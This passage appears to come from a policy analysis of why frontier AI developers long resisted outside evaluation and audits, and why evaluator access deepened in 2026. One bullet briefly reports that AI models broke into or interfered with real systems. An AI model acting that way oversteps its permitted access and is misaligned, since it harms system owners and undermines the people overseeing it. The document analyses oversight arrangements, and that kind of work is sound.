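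| Too few evaluators | Existing evaluators have plenty of access and too many invitations | They had to choose between projects, but most had little access |
| Fear of the findings | Companies prefer checks whose results they control | The checks that spread furthest were of this kind |

### Secrecy and security

The mechanisms that reveal the most have spread the least, as the secrecy objection would predict. Hardly any outsiders measure a developer's computing use or read its logs. But the objection does not explain why privacy-preserving techniques and secure hardware, which reveal the least, have not got beyond pilots.

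This comparison is weaker than it looks, since those techniques were not ready in 2020. The chip used in both GPU enclave trials came out only in 2022, and support for academic computing depends mainly on governments. The small practical obstacles that evaluators met are a better test, because removing them would have revealed nothing about how a company trains its models.

Brundage and colleagues list many of these obstacles. Companies set "crushingly low" limits on how many queries an evaluator could run. They changed models in the middle of a test, or replaced them with weaker versions when demand was high, without telling the evaluator. They often refused to promise not to train on evaluators' questions. Higher limits would have used more computing power, and longer tests might have delayed a launch. But telling an evaluator that the model has changed takes little effort and reveals no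 secret. Neglect seems the most likely explanation for some of this, which would mean that outside evaluation was not important enough for anyone at the company to fix the problem.

Companies with similar secrets also disclosed different amounts about their evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have valuable weights and training methods, but Google DeepMind disclosed less than the other two, even though naming an evaluator doesn't expose a training method.

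The security objection explains Meta's record on outside evaluation particularly poorly. Meta published the weights of its main models for years, so it had no reason to fear that an evaluator would steal them. If fear of theft had been the main obstacle, Meta should have been among the developers most open to outside evaluators before release, but it was among the least consistent. Meta could reply that anyone can test a published model without permission, but outsiders still need its permission to examine the company's decisions or test a model it has yet to release.

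Security and secrecy explain why developers refused to do some specific things, such as give evaluators copies of the weights or show them the reward code, but not why there was so little outside verification of other kinds.

### Cost and competition

If money had been the obstacle, Google and Meta should have led in adopting outside verification, because they have earned far more than OpenAI and Anthropic throughout this period. Cost may still explain why smaller developers did little. Among the largest companies, the only expense that could have mattered is staff time, which is scarce even at a rich company.

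Competition is a more plausible explanation. In the two-company game, each company refuses a check that would delay it, but both gain from a rule that binds them equally. Brundage and colleagues also warn that if only some companies participate, the responsible ones are at a disadvantage.

If competition was the main obstacle, though, developers should have welcomed a legal duty to undergo audits. California's laws apply to any frontier developer that does business in the state, which includes all the leading American ones. Yet most of them opposed SB 1047, and the audit requirements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act were removed before the bills became law. A developer could answer that state laws do little to restrain Chinese rivals, or that it wanted a single national rule. The preference for a national rule fits OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act, but it doesn't explain why audits in particular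 were dropped from state laws that otherwise passed.

Joint promises had little effect before 2026. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul commitments on safety in May 2024, but CSIS ranks them among the least demanding of the nine frameworks it compared. A year and a half after the signing, most evaluators still had only ordinary access.

The events of September 2026 fit the competition explanation better. Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators and OpenAI made the same promise within days, so by then neither had much to lose. But METR had begun work at Anthropic a month earlier, on 12 August. A company that believed acting alone would put it at too great a disadvantage would have waited. METR's work also did not delay any release, so the delay objection barely applied to it.

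### Missing laws, standards and evaluators

For most of the period no American law required outside checks, which explains much of the slow uptake. Listed companies must have their accounts audited every year, but AI developers could decide for each model whether to allow outside checks and on what terms. The lack of a legal duty cannot be the whole explanation, since the companies lobbied over whether to create one. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic gave METR deeper access in 2026 than any law required.

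Some of the same developers already admit outside auditors for security certification. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security audits, such as those for the ISO 27001 certificate, as mature and widely adopted. These auditors see sensitive material, including how a company controls access to its systems. But they work to a published standard, the company knows in advance what they will examine, and customers ask for the certificate.

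AI evaluation had no standard audit that a company could buy or a customer could ask for. Companies negotiated nearly every evaluation separately and in confidence, and evaluators used different definitions of a dangerous capability. There is still little agreement about which risks matter most or how to measure them, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

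The comparison with security audits suggests that missing standards explain the slow uptake better than secrecy does. It isn't conclusive, because security auditors don't need to read training code and a certificate rarely contains anything embarrassing.

Companies can also make a lack of standards worse. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders have verified few claims partly because developers have made few that are specific enough. Only developers can make their own claims more precise, but their safety policies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and describe safeguards vaguely.

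There were too few evaluators to examine every model, but staffing was not the main bottleneck, because most evaluators who took part had less access than they could have used. They could do little more than send questions to a model. The shortage is also partly an effect of slow uptake, since few people train as evaluators when companies rarely let them do the work. It is likely to matter more as Illinois's audits begin and other laws possibly follow.

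### Fear of what evaluators find

An evaluation may produce a written record that a company knew its model was dangerous. If the model later harms someone, that person's lawyers will want the record. Brundage and colleagues note that courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in releasing frontier AI, so a company cannot know in advance whether a finding will make it liable.

An audit can also help a company in court, since a good report can help show that it took care. A company's interest in an audit therefore depends on what it expects the auditor to find, and a developer that suspects a problem may prefer not to have it in writing.

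Developers' fear of what outside verification might find fits the pattern of uptake better than most of their objections do. A developer usually chooses its red team, sees the results first and can fix a flaw before anyone else hears of it. Bounties give it much the same control. Requirements to undergo audits and publish the results take that control away, and legislators removed them from the 2025 bills. The confidential contracts and OpenAI's right to approve publications are also consistent with this fear.

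Other motives would produce much of the same pattern. Red teaming and bounties are cheap and improve the product, so a company with nothing to hide would also adopt them early. A company that only wanted to protect trade secrets would also ask to approve reports. The stronger evidence comes from the few choices where no secret was at stake, such as Google's omission of a comparison with human experts, or the difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately about how fast its research was speeding up.

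Legislators could reduce the fear of liability by protecting companies that report and fix what an evaluator finds, though too much protection would excuse careless ones. The FRONTIER Act instead puts pressure on evaluators. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the flaw and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Evaluators would then have good reason to write down every problem, which should make audits more thorough but would also create more of the records that a nervous developer wants to avoid.

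### Why access deepened in 2026

Better protective technology probably isn't what persuaded developers to open up, because the new arrangements don't depend on it. METR's staff at Anthropic and the August investigators at OpenAI worked in person under confidentiality terms, and each company removed sensitive passages from the resulting reports. A developer could have offered the same arrangement in 2020. Google announced the most advanced technical pilot in late August 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic made the most far-reaching promises.

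The order of events points towards pressure, and towards a change in the models themselves:

- In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, and the White House began to consider reviews before release.
- By June, the government had set up its voluntary scheme, the Illinois legislature had passed its audit law, and Amodei had called for compulsory testing.
- In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI disclosed that models had broken into or interfered with real systems.
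- In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI backed a federal audit duty.

Amodei called for compulsory testing before the summer's incidents, so they cannot have been the cause. He gave Mythos as his main reason. The incidents probably explain why promises about a future law were followed by office space and login access for evaluators. Hashim also thinks the incidents changed the politics, and criticises Anthropic for offering a weaker bill just when a stronger one had become possible.

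Other industries have come under federal regulation either after causing harm or because they wanted public trust. Brundage and colleagues recall that the United States began requiring approval of new drugs after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. In aviation, industry leaders championed the federal law of 1926 because they thought people would not trust aeroplanes without it. AI companies had both reasons in 2026, since their agents had caused harm and they needed the trust of customers and investors.

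A company that changed its mind is hard to distinguish from one that gave in to pressure, because both would have reacted to the same events. Better evidence comes from how companies act when they could quietly ask for less verification. OpenAI signed agreements in November, although Mowshowitz thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. Anthropic let METR publish an awkward comparison between its public and private reports, but its draft bill provided no official check on evaluators' competence.

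California may soon provide another test. On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act. The state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so these developers could no longer choose their own. The state could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that the public still depends too much on what companies choose to reveal. It is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face met the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53. Companies that sincerely want embedded evaluators have little reason to oppose the idea itself, but they could reasonably object that officials might choose evaluators badly or that a state evaluator's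 files would give thieves a new target.

### How little is known about motives

No published survey seems to have asked frontier developers which requests for access they refused and why. Hurel and colleagues included developers' staff in their workshops, but asked what an attacker could do with each kind of access. Brundage and colleagues relied partly on their own experience where they had no published sources. Several of them work for evaluators, so they are well informed about what evaluators failed to get, but less so about discussions inside the companies.

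Companies' public statements are weak evidence, because a company would give a respectable reason whether or not it was the real one. Anonymous accounts of negotiations are somewhat better, although each source may want the talks to look a certain way. Draft bills are better still. Although they don't show why a company wanted a provision, they do show which provisions it wanted when it did not expect the public to read the draft.

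Nearly all the evidence also comes from about half a dozen companies, which watch and copy one another and so are not independent cases. Law, public concern and the models' abilities all changed in the same few months of 2026, which makes their effects hard to separate. Within these limits, the evidence is clearest against cost as the main obstacle for the largest companies, and against the idea that developers were waiting for better technology. It is consistent with a mixture of missing duties, missing standards and a wish to control the findings, but it does not show how much each contributed.

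Developers could improve the evidence with little effort by publishing a list of the access requests they refuse, with a reason for each. The FRONTIER Act would produce part of this record by requiring companies to justify their redactions.
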